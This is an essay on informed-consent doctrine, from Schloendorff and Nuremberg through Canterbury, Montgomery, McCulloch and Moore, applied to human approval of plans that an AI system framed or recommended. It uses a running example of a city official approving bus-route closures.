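# Informed consent as a model for human approval of AI-shaped decisions

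## What informed consent is and why AI raises the question

Informed consent is permission given voluntarily by a person who is able to decide, has received the relevant information and understands it. Doctors and medical researchers must obtain it before most serious interventions. Courts, government commissions and philosophers have argued for about a century over when a patient's agreement counts as informed consent.

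Suppose a patient signs a consent form the evening before an operation, after a surgeon has explained the risks. Elsewhere, a city official signs a plan to close six bus routes. An AI system chose which routes to compare, wrote the briefing and recommended the plan. Both signatures authorize other people to act. Medicine has detailed tests for whether the patient's consent is valid, but the tests for the official's approval are much less developed.

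The official has made an AI-shaped decision, meaning that a human formally decided but an AI system selected, framed, recommended or proposed what the human decided. The official's approval is genuine if it meets the conditions of valid consent, and otherwise it is only a signature. Whether medicine's conditions are the right ones depends on what consent does and why people require it.

### The consent transaction

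According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, person A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain description of what B will do. Either of them may have proposed it. For example, a man may agree to let a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam that the physician suggested, but his consent does not cover touching for some other purpose.

Valid consent turns an act that would have wronged a person into a permissible one. Philosophers sometimes call this the "moral magic" of consent. Without it, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is normally impermissible, even if it would help the patient and every physician recommends it. A patient with no medical expertise can therefore veto what many experts recommend, but this veto does not entitle the patient to whatever he or she chooses. For example, a patient on an organ waiting list cannot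 claim the next kidney just by wanting it.

In the bus case, A is the official and B is whoever will carry out the closures. This case differs from the clinic in two ways. First, the closures mostly affect bus riders and hardly affect the official, and whether one person may consent for others is a separate problem. Second, the AI system wrote the description. A's permission covers an action only as it was described to A, so whoever writes the description has a large say in what A has permitted.

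### Where the requirement came from

For most of its history, medicine did not require informed consent. According to the reference article *History of Informed Consent*, physicians from the Hippocratic writers onward chose what to disclose by what they thought would benefit the patient, and many defended outright deception. Nineteenth-century surgeons did ask permission, largely because operating on an unwilling patient was difficult and could lead to a lawsuit.

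The consent case that lawyers cite most often began in January 1908, when Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach complaint. By her account, she agreed to be examined under ether so that doctors could identify a lump, but told them not to operate. Surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost several fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote in *Schloendorff v. Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) that any mentally sound adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault.

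Schloendorff still lost, because the court held that the hospital was not liable for its physicians, whom it considered independent practitioners. The doctors denied her story, and the court assumed it was true only for the purposes of the appeal. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), which draws on newly discovered hospital records, notes that earlier scholars had questioned the case's status as a symbol of patient self-determination. LSU Law points out that Cardozo required only bare permission, with no duty to explain anything. Still, the case clearly shows that consent to one procedure does not extend to another, since by her account Schloendorff had agreed to an examination under ether but not to surgery.

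*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, free power of choice, and enough knowledge and comprehension to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment is personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent, and nobody may delegate that duty "with impunity". That clause may be relevant to organisations that use software to collect approvals.

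*The AEC's Reaction*, by the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), describes a letter of November 1947 in which the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission called for "informed consent in writing" from patients in human experiments. The phrase "informed consent" is usually dated to 1957, ten years after that letter. Researchers had already carried out seventeen plutonium injections that did not meet the letter's standard, and the commission kept them secret.

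The phrase "informed consent" appeared in a court opinion in 1957, in the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo had woken with paralysed legs after doctors injected a contrast dye into his aorta to take X-rays, and they admitted that they had not explained the procedure's risks. The judges held that a physician is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for an "intelligent consent". They also gave physicians discretion in discussing risk with frightened patients, as long as it was consistent with "the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent", but did not explain how a doctor could do both. Salgo had won at trial, but the judges reversed that judgment because of errors in the jury instructions and ordered a retrial, so neither of the two founding cases ended with a win for the patient. In later cases, courts addressed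 how much a doctor must say, including in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) in the United States and *Montgomery* (2015) in the United Kingdom.

In 1979 the US government published *The Belmont Report*, by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. One of the abuses that led to it was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed untreated syphilis in Black men for decades without telling them what disease they had. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It goes beyond Salgo by requiring investigators to find out whether the subject has understood, an obligation that grows with the risk.

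### The four conditions

Add capacity to the Belmont three and the result is the standard list:

- Disclosure is telling the person the information relevant to the decision. The law concentrates on material information, to which a reasonable person in that position, or this particular person, would attach significance.
- Comprehension is the person's actual grasp of what the other party disclosed and of what he or she is authorizing.
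- Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may have it for a simple, low-risk procedure and lack it for a complicated one.
- Voluntariness is freedom of the decision from control by others, such as coercion or manipulation.

Unlike the other elements usually listed, disclosure is not always necessary for informed consent. A surgeon who needs an operation in her own specialty can give well-informed consent even if nobody tells her anything. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) use a case like this in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* to argue that the usual list reflects the concerns of medical convention and malpractice law. An institution can check what a doctor said far more easily than what a patient understood, so it is tempting to focus on disclosure. The same temptation exists with AI systems, which can record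 every briefing they display and every click that follows.

### Two meanings of one phrase

Faden and Beauchamp's main contribution is to distinguish two senses of informed consent. In autonomous authorization, a person permits something intentionally, with understanding and without being controlled by others, regardless of the paperwork. Effective consent is consent that satisfies legal or institutional rules.

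Autonomous authorization and effective consent can each occur without the other. Their example of autonomous authorization without effective consent is Carol, a nineteen-year-old whose identical twin needs a kidney after a car accident. Carol has expected this for years, and she agrees to donate after talking it through with the transplant team and with friends. But the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her parents sue. For effective consent without autonomous authorization, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if this patient did not. Even if the doctor told the patient nothing, the consent stands if a reasonable person would have agreed once informed.

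Authorizing is also more than going along with something. A child who submits to a headteacher's spanking has not authorized it, and Faden and Beauchamp think many patients submit to doctors in much the same way. People who authorize something use their own right or power to let someone else act, and take on some responsibility for the result. They have to understand that saying yes does this. Many doctors have not thought of consent this way. In a 1982 survey described in *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden 1995), only 26 percent of US physicians connected the term with a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things.

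The city official's signature is effective consent if it follows the city's sign-off rules. Whether it is also an autonomous authorization depends on what the official understood and whether they meant to take responsibility for the closures or just pass the document along. The fact that an AI system wrote the plan does not settle this. For Faden and Beauchamp, it is "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized originates". This seems right, but the origin can matter indirectly, because a system that picks the options and writes the briefing can affect both what the official understands and how free they are to choose differently.

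We can use the distinction to judge approval rules. Other things equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer real ones (Carol's) and accepts fewer false ones (the North Carolina patient's). Faden and Beauchamp don't set a percentage that rules must reach, and they accept that institutions must also weigh cost, efficiency and patients' welfare. A city that required a click for each of two hundred small changes would probably collect many false approvals.

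*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorization as the standard for consent to clinical research. It belongs to a family of views on which consent can be valid if the person asking behaved fairly and gave the other a real opportunity to understand, even if the other didn't use it. By that measure, an official who skims an honest briefing has consented and is responsible for whatever he or she missed. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* disputes the separation of effective consent from autonomous authorization. It reconstructs a complaint that the law treats anyone who gives legally valid consent as having decided autonomously, whether or not they did, which makes informed consent a legal fiction.

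The dispute with the fair-transaction view is about what the approval is for. A fair opportunity may be enough if the purpose is to decide who may complain afterwards. But if the purpose is to ensure that a person actually judged the plan, an unread briefing defeats it, however fairly the system presented the facts. The bus riders have reason to care about this second purpose, since they gain nothing from the official being at fault.

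### Which reasons extend beyond the body

Faden and Beauchamp would not call the official's approval informed consent. They restrict the term to medicine and research, and observe that people who deal in contracts and leases talk about "express written consent" instead. Extending the model to AI therefore needs an argument based on the reasons for requiring consent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seven reasons for requiring informed consent. Two of them, self-ownership and personal integrity, rest mainly on a person's special relation to their own body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin remarked that he could move out of a house his architect had botched, but not out of his body. These two reasons give little support for requiring consent to decisions about bus routes. The other five give more support, to different degrees.

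The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects patients, who usually know their own interests best and care about them most. But physicians are often better judges of health, and algorithms may come to predict which treatments patients will later be glad they had. An official's approval protects people only if the official notices something that the AI system missed, so protection becomes a weaker reason to require approval as the systems improve.

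Autonomy, the most popular justification for informed consent since the 1970s, is about governing one's own life. It has trouble explaining why doctors may not operate by force on a patient who refuses surgery because of a simple factual mistake, since his refusal is not autonomous. It also needs adjusting for the official, who is exercising the powers of an office rather than governing their own life. Medical consent and official approval still share the idea that a decision belongs to somebody, and that an adviser should not take it over by steering that person.

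Consent requirements guard against deceit, coercion and exploitation. This reason for requiring consent applies to AI-shaped decisions with little change, since a misleading briefing is a kind of deceit whether a doctor or a machine produced it. But it does not explain everything doctors owe patients, because a doctor whose honest explanation fails should still try again. Consent requirements also protect trust, which matters for AI-shaped decisions too. Patients who learn of violations may stop following medical advice or registering as organ donors, and residents who learn that nobody read the plans might react similarly. The standard objection to the argument from trust is that operating on someone without consent would be wrong even if no one ever found out.

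Non-domination, the principle that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, is probably the strongest argument for extending informed consent to AI-shaped decisions. The risk of such control is greatest where one side knows much more than the other, as with research subjects and, increasingly, people who rely on AI systems. Critics object that the principle doesn't explain why a closely monitored doctor, who cannot exercise arbitrary control, must still ask for consent. Similarly, the better an AI system is supervised from outside, the less each individual approval is needed to prevent such control.

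Even where the reasons for informed consent apply outside medicine, its conditions may differ. A car seller generally need not check that the buyer has understood everything, and cannot undo the sale after a change of mind, while a patient can withdraw from surgery. Within medicine, the need for robust consent rises when an intervention is risky, high-impact or value-laden, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. By that standard, closing six bus routes requires much more robust consent than moving a meeting.

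### Tool, adviser or agent

An AI system can enter a consent transaction in three different places, and the conditions come under strain in different ways.

AI can be a tool that someone uses on the person whose consent is needed. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which deals with diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes telling patients in plain language that a computer system has analysed their data, that it works from learned patterns, and that they may ask for human review. This is ordinary medical consent with extra information, which a health worker could give.

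An AI system can be an adviser, as in the bus case. It carries out nothing itself, but it both recommends the plan and supplies much of what the approver knows about it. Patients have always been in this position with doctors, and it is a position in which comprehension and voluntariness matter most. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, makes the general point that having information is not the same as understanding it.

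Or it can be an agent that asks permission to act, which makes the AI system B. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single instruction may then trigger many smaller actions across several services and other AI agents. For example, an agent booking a restaurant table may also pass on the user's address. Designers can have the agent ask only when it departs from the expected path, but how large a departure should prompt a request is still an open question. Ordinary consent covers a particular purpose with reasonably foreseeable results, and the person can withdraw it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that AI systems make these conditions harder to meet, partly because they involve so many actors and stages.

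In one afternoon, a single hospital AI system might read a patient's scan, recommend surgery, and ask for permission to book the operating theatre and send the patient's records to another clinic. A patient who agreed to the scan has not yet agreed to the surgery or the transfer of records.

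## What must be disclosed

A surgeon cannot tell a patient everything about an operation, so somebody has to decide what the surgeon may leave out. Courts have used three standards:

- Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what responsible members of their profession would disclose.
- Under the reasonable-person standard, they must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.
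- Under the individual standard, they must disclose whatever this particular patient would consider significant.

Suppose an operation to remove a lump from the neck has a 1 percent risk of leaving the patient's voice slightly weaker, and responsible surgeons don't usually mention it. The table shows whether a surgeon would have to mention the risk to each of three patients.

| Patient | Professional | Reasonable person | Individual |
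|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has cancer and no special interest in her voice | No | Probably not | No |
| Ben has a harmless lump that he could leave alone | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Cora has cancer and lives for her choir, which she has not mentioned | No | Probably not | Yes |

The professional standard requires the same disclosure for everybody, because it depends only on what surgeons do. The reasonable-person standard helps Ben, who has a real choice about whether to take the risk. Only the individual standard protects Cora, but under it her surgeon is at fault for not knowing something she never told him.

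### From Canterbury to Montgomery

In the United States, the best-known attack on the professional standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist, had severe pain between his shoulder blades. The neurosurgeon William Spence suspected a ruptured disc and recommended a laminectomy, in which the surgeon cuts away the back part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. A few hours later he could not move his legs, and he still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

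Spence testified that about 1 percent of laminectomies lead to paralysis, even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might put them off surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for Spence and the hospital without letting the jury decide, but the appeals court ordered a new trial.

The judges in Canterbury v. Spence (1972) objected to the professional standard, which most American courts then used and which required doctors to disclose only what doctors customarily disclosed. They doubted that any such custom really existed. A court might mistake doctors' silence for a custom, and an expert witness who described the custom might only be giving a personal opinion. The judges also objected that even a real custom would let doctors decide how much patients get to know, when the right to choose a treatment belongs to the patient.

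In Canterbury v. Spence, the judges ruled that a risk is material when a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant in deciding on the treatment. Doctors must disclose the treatment's hazards, the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing. They need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, but even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. The judges agreed that a standard based on what each individual patient considered significant would be best for patients, but rejected it because doctors would have to guess what that was. Canterbury won the appeal, but the jury at the second trial found for Spence, his doctor.

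British judges kept the professional standard for longer. In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (House of Lords, 1985), a woman with persistent arm and shoulder pain had agreed to an operation on her neck, which left her partly paralysed. One surgeon put the risk of damage to a nerve root or the spinal cord at 1 to 2 percent, and the experts put the risk to the spinal cord alone at under 1 percent. The trial judge found that her surgeon had probably mentioned the nerve root but not the spinal cord. He had also not told her that she could decline the operation. He died before the trial, so the court could not hear his account.

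Mrs Sidaway lost, but the Lords disagreed about why. Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. He thought an unrequested warning could only deter patients from treatment that was good for them, though he conceded that a person with a judge's education would want to hear the risks. Lord Scarman preferred a reasonable-person test but thought Mrs Sidaway had not proved her case under it either. Lord Bridge would have left disclosure mainly to medical opinion, but let a judge step in where a risk was so serious that any prudent doctor would mention it, such as a 10 percent risk of a stroke.

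Thirty years later, the UK Supreme Court abandoned the Bolam test for the disclosure of risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders are too wide to follow. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan testified that if she told diabetic women about it, they would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. During the delivery, the baby's shoulders got stuck and he was short of oxygen for twelve minutes. He was born with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

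The Scottish courts had ruled against Mrs Montgomery largely because they treated the risk of serious injury to the baby as the relevant one. Doctors and midwives resolve most cases of shoulder dystocia by simple means. The risk of a serious nerve injury to the baby's arm was about 0.2 percent, and the risk of the baby losing oxygen through a trapped cord was below 0.1 percent. The Supreme Court said that the relevant risk was shoulder dystocia itself, a frightening emergency that also endangers the mother and had a nearly 10 percent chance of happening. The size of the risk therefore depended on which event a doctor counted.

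Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The judges took the second part of this test from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which a woman already blind in one eye risked losing the sight of the other. The test would protect Cora if she had asked her surgeon whether she could sing at Christmas.

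The UK Supreme Court also refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, because a risk's importance depends on how it would affect the patient's life and on the alternatives. It also rejected the idea that patients must ask about risks to be told of them. Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but the lower courts held that she had not asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court pointed out that the patients who know least are the least able to ask specific questions and most need the answers.

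### Who decides what counts as an alternative

Under *Montgomery*, doctors must disclose "reasonable" alternatives, but the judgment left open who decides which ones are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court considered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital twice in two weeks with chest pains. Some test results suggested pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, saw him on 3 April 2012. He told her he had no pain, and the diagnosis was uncertain, so she did not think anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen were appropriate and did not mention them. He went home on 6 April and died the next day after a cardiac arrest.

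McCulloch's family argued that his doctor should have told him about the drugs. One expert would usually prescribe them even to a patient without pain, because they might reduce the fluid around the heart. Another saw no benefit without pain and thought McCulloch's stomach problems were a reason to avoid them. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable.

The Supreme Court ruled for the hospital. It held that the professional standard determines which alternatives are reasonable, and gave an example. Suppose a condition has ten possible treatments, each supported by responsible doctors. A doctor judges that only four of them are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees. The doctor must describe all four, along with doing nothing if that is also reasonable, but may leave out the other six, even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors would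 offer them.

The family's lawyer objected that this "hollows out" the patient's right to choose. It does mean two patients with the same illness could get different lists of treatments from different doctors, and neither would know what the other had heard. The judges replied that the family's rule would make doctors describe treatments they considered unsuitable and would overwhelm patients with information. Doctors would also have to guess which treatments a court might later call reasonable.

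These are good reasons not to make doctors describe every possible treatment, but they are weaker when a doctor knows that respectable colleagues disagree. The doctor could have said in one sentence that some cardiologists would prescribe ibuprofen, and McCulloch could then have asked why she would not. The judges considered a duty of this kind and rejected it, partly because they wanted a rule that doctors could easily apply.

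British law now uses two standards for disclosure. The court decides which risks of a treatment a patient must be told about, while the medical profession decides which treatments count as options.

### Withholding information and proving harm

Doctors have a few excuses for not disclosing a material risk. They may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and they need not press information on a patient who has said they don't want it. The most controversial excuse is therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold information because disclosing it would harm the patient. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit gave the example of patients who become too distressed to decide rationally. Under the British version, the doctor must reasonably believe that disclosure would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health".

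Both courts saw that this excuse could defeat the disclosure rule, because a doctor who expects a patient to refuse a treatment can easily conclude that the truth would harm the patient. Both therefore ruled that a likely refusal does not justify silence. McLellan's policy failed for this reason. She kept quiet about the risk of shoulder dystocia because disclosing it would have changed what women chose. In the United States, the doctor must also produce the evidence for the privilege, because the doctor has it.

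An uninformed patient wins damages only if the undisclosed risk came about and caused harm, and the patient shows that disclosure would have led to a different decision. It is hard to know what someone would have decided. A paralysed patient will probably say, and sincerely believe, that he would have refused the operation. The *Canterbury* judges did not want the outcome to depend on "the patient's hindsight and bitterness", so they asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done. This test is fairer to doctors but works badly for unusual patients. Cora loses if a prudent person would have had her operation, even if she would certainly have refused it.

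In *Montgomery* the judges asked what Mrs Montgomery would probably have done. The trial judge considered how she would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury, and decided that she would have gone ahead with a vaginal delivery anyway. The UK Supreme Court instead asked how she would have reacted to the 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia. It relied heavily on evidence from her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, that she would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean.

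The House of Lords relaxed the requirement in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not told his patient that her back operation carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious nerve damage. If she had known, she would not have had the operation when she did, but she might have had it later at the same risk. A majority of the Lords still found for her.

Causation matters for deciding who owes damages, but it is a poor guide to whether an approval was genuine. If Canterbury had left hospital in good health, he would have had no claim, but he would have been just as ignorant of the risk when he agreed to the surgery. Likewise, an official who approves a bus plan without knowing its main drawback has given a poorly informed approval, even if the plan turns out well.

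### The adviser's own interests

Patients may also need to know why a doctor is recommending something. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), decided by the Supreme Court of California, John Moore sued over his treatment for leukaemia at the University of California, Los Angeles. His doctor, David Golde, had recommended in October 1976 that he have his spleen removed. According to Moore, Golde arranged before the operation to take parts of the spleen for research, without telling him. Over the next seven years, Moore travelled several times from Seattle to Los Angeles to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm because he believed his health required it.

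Meanwhile, Golde developed a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company, which agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. Moore said that when he asked whether his cells had commercial value, the defendants told him they had none.

The court had to decide only whether Moore would have a case if his allegations were true. It rejected his claim that the defendants had in effect stolen his cells, but held that a doctor must disclose personal interests, including research and financial ones, that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgment. Golde argued that research on a spleen already outside the body could not harm the patient. The judges agreed for cases in which the doctor plans the research only after the operation. But a doctor who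 already plans to do the research might recommend the operation partly because of it, perhaps without realising, and a reasonable patient would want to know that. The doctor must therefore disclose the plan even if removing the spleen is good treatment.

The judges acknowledged that this kind of disclosure could distract patients from their health, but thought patients should decide what matters to them. But their rule had a large gap. The university, Golde's fellow researcher and the companies were not Moore's doctors, so they had no duty of their own to tell him anything and could be liable only through Golde.

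### Telling patients that AI was used

All these cases concern human advisers. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) offers what Cohen describes as the first in-depth analysis of how the doctrine applies to medical AI. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient with prostate cancer to have surgery instead of having the tumour monitored. She carefully explains the operation and its risks, but does not mention that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his health record. Cohen concludes that she would generally not be liable for this omission under existing American law.

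He lists situations in which he thinks a court might decide differently. The patient might have asked about AI, the system might be especially opaque or have had an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital might have used it to cut costs rather than to improve the patient's health. The last resembles *Moore*, since cutting costs is in the hospital's interest. An outsized role has become more likely since he wrote. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians checking its actions only at first.

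Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, are more sympathetic to disclosure. Doctors do not usually tell patients about automatic electrocardiogram readers, although these also affect treatment. Mello, Char and Xu distinguish AI from these tools because many patients would think differently about their care if they knew that AI was guiding it. In recent surveys, 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

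These figures support disclosure but do not quite show that the use of AI is material. A patient can want to know something that would not affect the decision, and patients who report discomfort in a survey may feel differently once they learn that the system makes fewer mistakes than the doctor.

According to *Consent All the Way Down*, a critique of their article, Mello, Char and Xu base disclosure of an AI tool on how much physical harm it could cause and how much patients could usefully do with the information. Hospitals should seek consent if both are high and notify patients if only one is. If both are low, they need do neither. For instance, hospitals would notify patients that AI drafted an email, because a patient who knows this may be quicker to question something odd.

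The critique mainly objects that the framework relies on staff to catch the system's errors, even though it acknowledges that staff often defer to the system. The framework also relies on hospitals to assess their own tools. In a 2025 survey, only 8 percent of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that cannot assess a tool will be tempted to put it in the category that requires no action. But the critique accepts that disclosure has drawbacks. Patients rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' messages, then rated them significantly lower after learning that AI had drafted them.

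Some legislatures have acted before the courts. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Neither law requires anyone to disclose which options the system rejected or how often it is wrong, which would probably be more useful to a patient deciding what to do than knowing that AI was involved.

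### What an AI adviser would have to disclose

Whoever chooses which options to present shapes the decision before anyone discloses a risk. For the official who signed a plan to close six bus routes, the AI system might have generated forty ways to save money and shown only three, each of which closed some routes. One of the other thirty-seven might have kept every route and used smaller buses. Even if the briefing had described the risks of the three plans perfectly, the official would still have closed bus routes.

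The official also cannot ask about options they do not know exist, just as Mrs Montgomery could not ask about shoulder dystocia. So omitted options are the first candidate for material information. Under *McCulloch*, a doctor may leave options off a shortlist only if a responsible body of doctors would support doing so. This test is hard to apply to AI systems, which have no profession of their own. For bus routes, we could ask whether responsible transport planners would have dropped the smaller buses, but this would work less well for options that human planners cannot assess. Disclosing omitted options is also less likely to overwhelm people here, because software can put the rejected plans in an appendix, with a line on why it dropped each one.

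The second candidate for disclosure is the system's objective, which often explains the omissions. If the system was minimising spending in the current financial year, it would reject smaller buses because the city has to buy them first. An official who learned this might ask for a new list with a five-year horizon, but would have no reason to if told only that the system "optimises efficiency".

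*Moore* suggests that the operator's interests are material too. If the vendor takes a percentage of whatever the city saves, a reasonable official would want to know that before accepting a list made up entirely of cuts. Like the companies in *Moore*, the vendor could deny any duty to disclose this, because it is not the official's doctor or lawyer, but cities could require the disclosure in their contracts.

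The last candidate for disclosure is the error rate, and the choice of figure matters as much as it did in *Montgomery*. Suppose the system's ridership forecasts are off by 5 percent on average but by 30 percent on routes that serve hospitals. If two of the six routes serve hospitals, the 5 percent figure is accurate but misleading. The official needs to know the error rate for hospital routes and the consequences an error could have, such as dialysis patients missing appointments.

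Many other facts about the system are not material by this test. A reasonable official would attach no significance to the model's parameter count, and a briefing full of such details would be worse than a short one. The second half of the *Montgomery* test could add to what must be disclosed, since a system that has worked with an official for months may have good evidence of what she cares about. If she has asked about wheelchair access in every previous meeting, a briefing that omits it leaves out something material to her.

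### Disclosure as protection for the discloser

A sceptic could reply that these disclosures help the vendor more than the official. Once the briefing lists the rejected plans, the objective, the fee and the error rates, the vendor can answer any complaint by pointing to the page where it disclosed the problem and blaming the official who signed.

The doctrine does have this effect to some extent, and the judges knew it. In *Montgomery* the UK Supreme Court spoke of patients "accepting responsibility for the taking of risks", and suggested that patients who knew the risks might be less inclined to sue. This seems fair when a patient has talked through two options with a doctor, but much less fair when the disclosure is too long to read. *Consent All the Way Down* compares AI disclosure in hospitals with privacy policies, which according to a 2008 estimate would take the average American about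 thirty working days a year to read. Companies have disclosed a great deal in those policies, but this has given users very little control.

The judges in *Montgomery* said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information", or by routinely demanding a signature. A vendor that mentioned the smaller buses only on page 212 would fail that standard. Judging whether the official could take in the information requires a test of understanding as well as of disclosure.

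*Consent All the Way Down* favors moving the evaluation of AI systems entirely from patients to intermediaries competent to judge the systems on their behalf, though it acknowledges that these intermediaries do not yet exist in healthcare. A city is better placed than a patient, since it could pay an independent planner to check the list of options before the official sees it. But someone would have to check that the planner was competent and had no stake in the outcome, and the official would still need to know what the planner found.

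The duty to disclose should also be kept separate from the duty to do the job well. A vendor that discloses a 30 percent error in its forecast for hospital routes should still have to improve the forecast. Medical law already works this way. Canterbury sued Spence for not mentioning the risk of paralysis and for performing the operation badly, and he sued the hospital for leaving him unattended. A full warning would have defeated only the first claim.

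## What must be understood

People can misunderstand information even when it is properly disclosed. For example, a vendor may print the 30 percent error for hospital routes on the first page of its briefing, and the official may think this means that 30 percent of the passengers are going to hospital. Philosophers disagree about whether an approval based on such a mistake is valid.

### Knowing that one is authorizing, and what

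In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish understanding that one is authorizing something from understanding what one is authorizing. An official who thinks her signature only confirms that she received the bus plan does not understand that she is authorizing it, even if she knows every detail. If she knows that her signature starts the closures but thinks they apply only at weekends, she does not understand what she is authorizing.

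In *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), the philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich add that a person must know how to give or refuse consent. Nearly every patient knows that signing a consent form means yes, so doctors rarely have to explain it. But they point out that a researcher would have to explain it in a culture where people don't normally agree to things by signing. Software users often need a similar explanation, because clicking "Next" may only turn a page in one program and approve a payment in another.

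*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), an earlier paper by Millum and Bromwich, addresses how much detail a person must know about what they are authorizing. It argues that both sides must share an understanding of what the consent newly permits. A patient asked for permission to "draw your blood" need not know how fast the needle will move. But if he thinks the doctor is an artist who wants to sketch his blood, his agreement does not permit her to put a needle in his arm.

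Their hardest case is Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert "a needle" into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin hypodermic needle of a blood test, but she uses a much wider gun needle. The consent form described it accurately and he could have looked at the equipment, but he didn't, and he would have refused if he had known. For Millum and Bromwich, the answer depends on what each of them took "needle" to mean:

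- If Vincent took it to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the gun needle, however much it surprises him.
- If he took it to mean a hypodermic needle and the doctor meant any medical needle, he has consented only to a hypodermic one.
- If he took it to mean a hypodermic needle and she meant the gun needle, he has consented to nothing.

An official might similarly approve "reducing service on route 14" thinking it means fewer evening buses, while the contractor thinks it means scrapping the route. By this test, the contractor has no valid permission to scrap it. The mistake is easier to make here than in the clinic because an AI system chose the words, and neither person can explain what they were supposed to mean.

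The contractor may still have done nothing wrong by relying on the signature. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who mishears a request to borrow her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower, and says yes. The borrower is permitted to take the blower, but if he had been asking to keep it, she could reasonably ask for it back. Similarly, the city could excuse the contractor and still restore route 14.

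### The therapeutic misconception

The best-known failure of understanding in medical research is the therapeutic misconception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many participants do not appreciate that a trial is meant to produce scientific knowledge, not necessarily to benefit them medically, or that they might receive a placebo. They therefore tend to overestimate the benefits of taking part and underestimate the risks.

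Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined trials. Twenty-nine percent agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and 40 percent were unsure, so at most 31 percent knew it was unproven. Sixty-four percent did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

A patient can remember everything on the consent form and still have the therapeutic misconception, because the misconception is about the trial's purpose. In ordinary care, patients can sensibly assume that a doctor offers a treatment because it will probably help. A patient who makes the same assumption in a trial will misread accurate information. An official could make a similar mistake by assuming that a planning system recommends whatever is best for bus riders, when the city has set it to minimise this year's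 spending.

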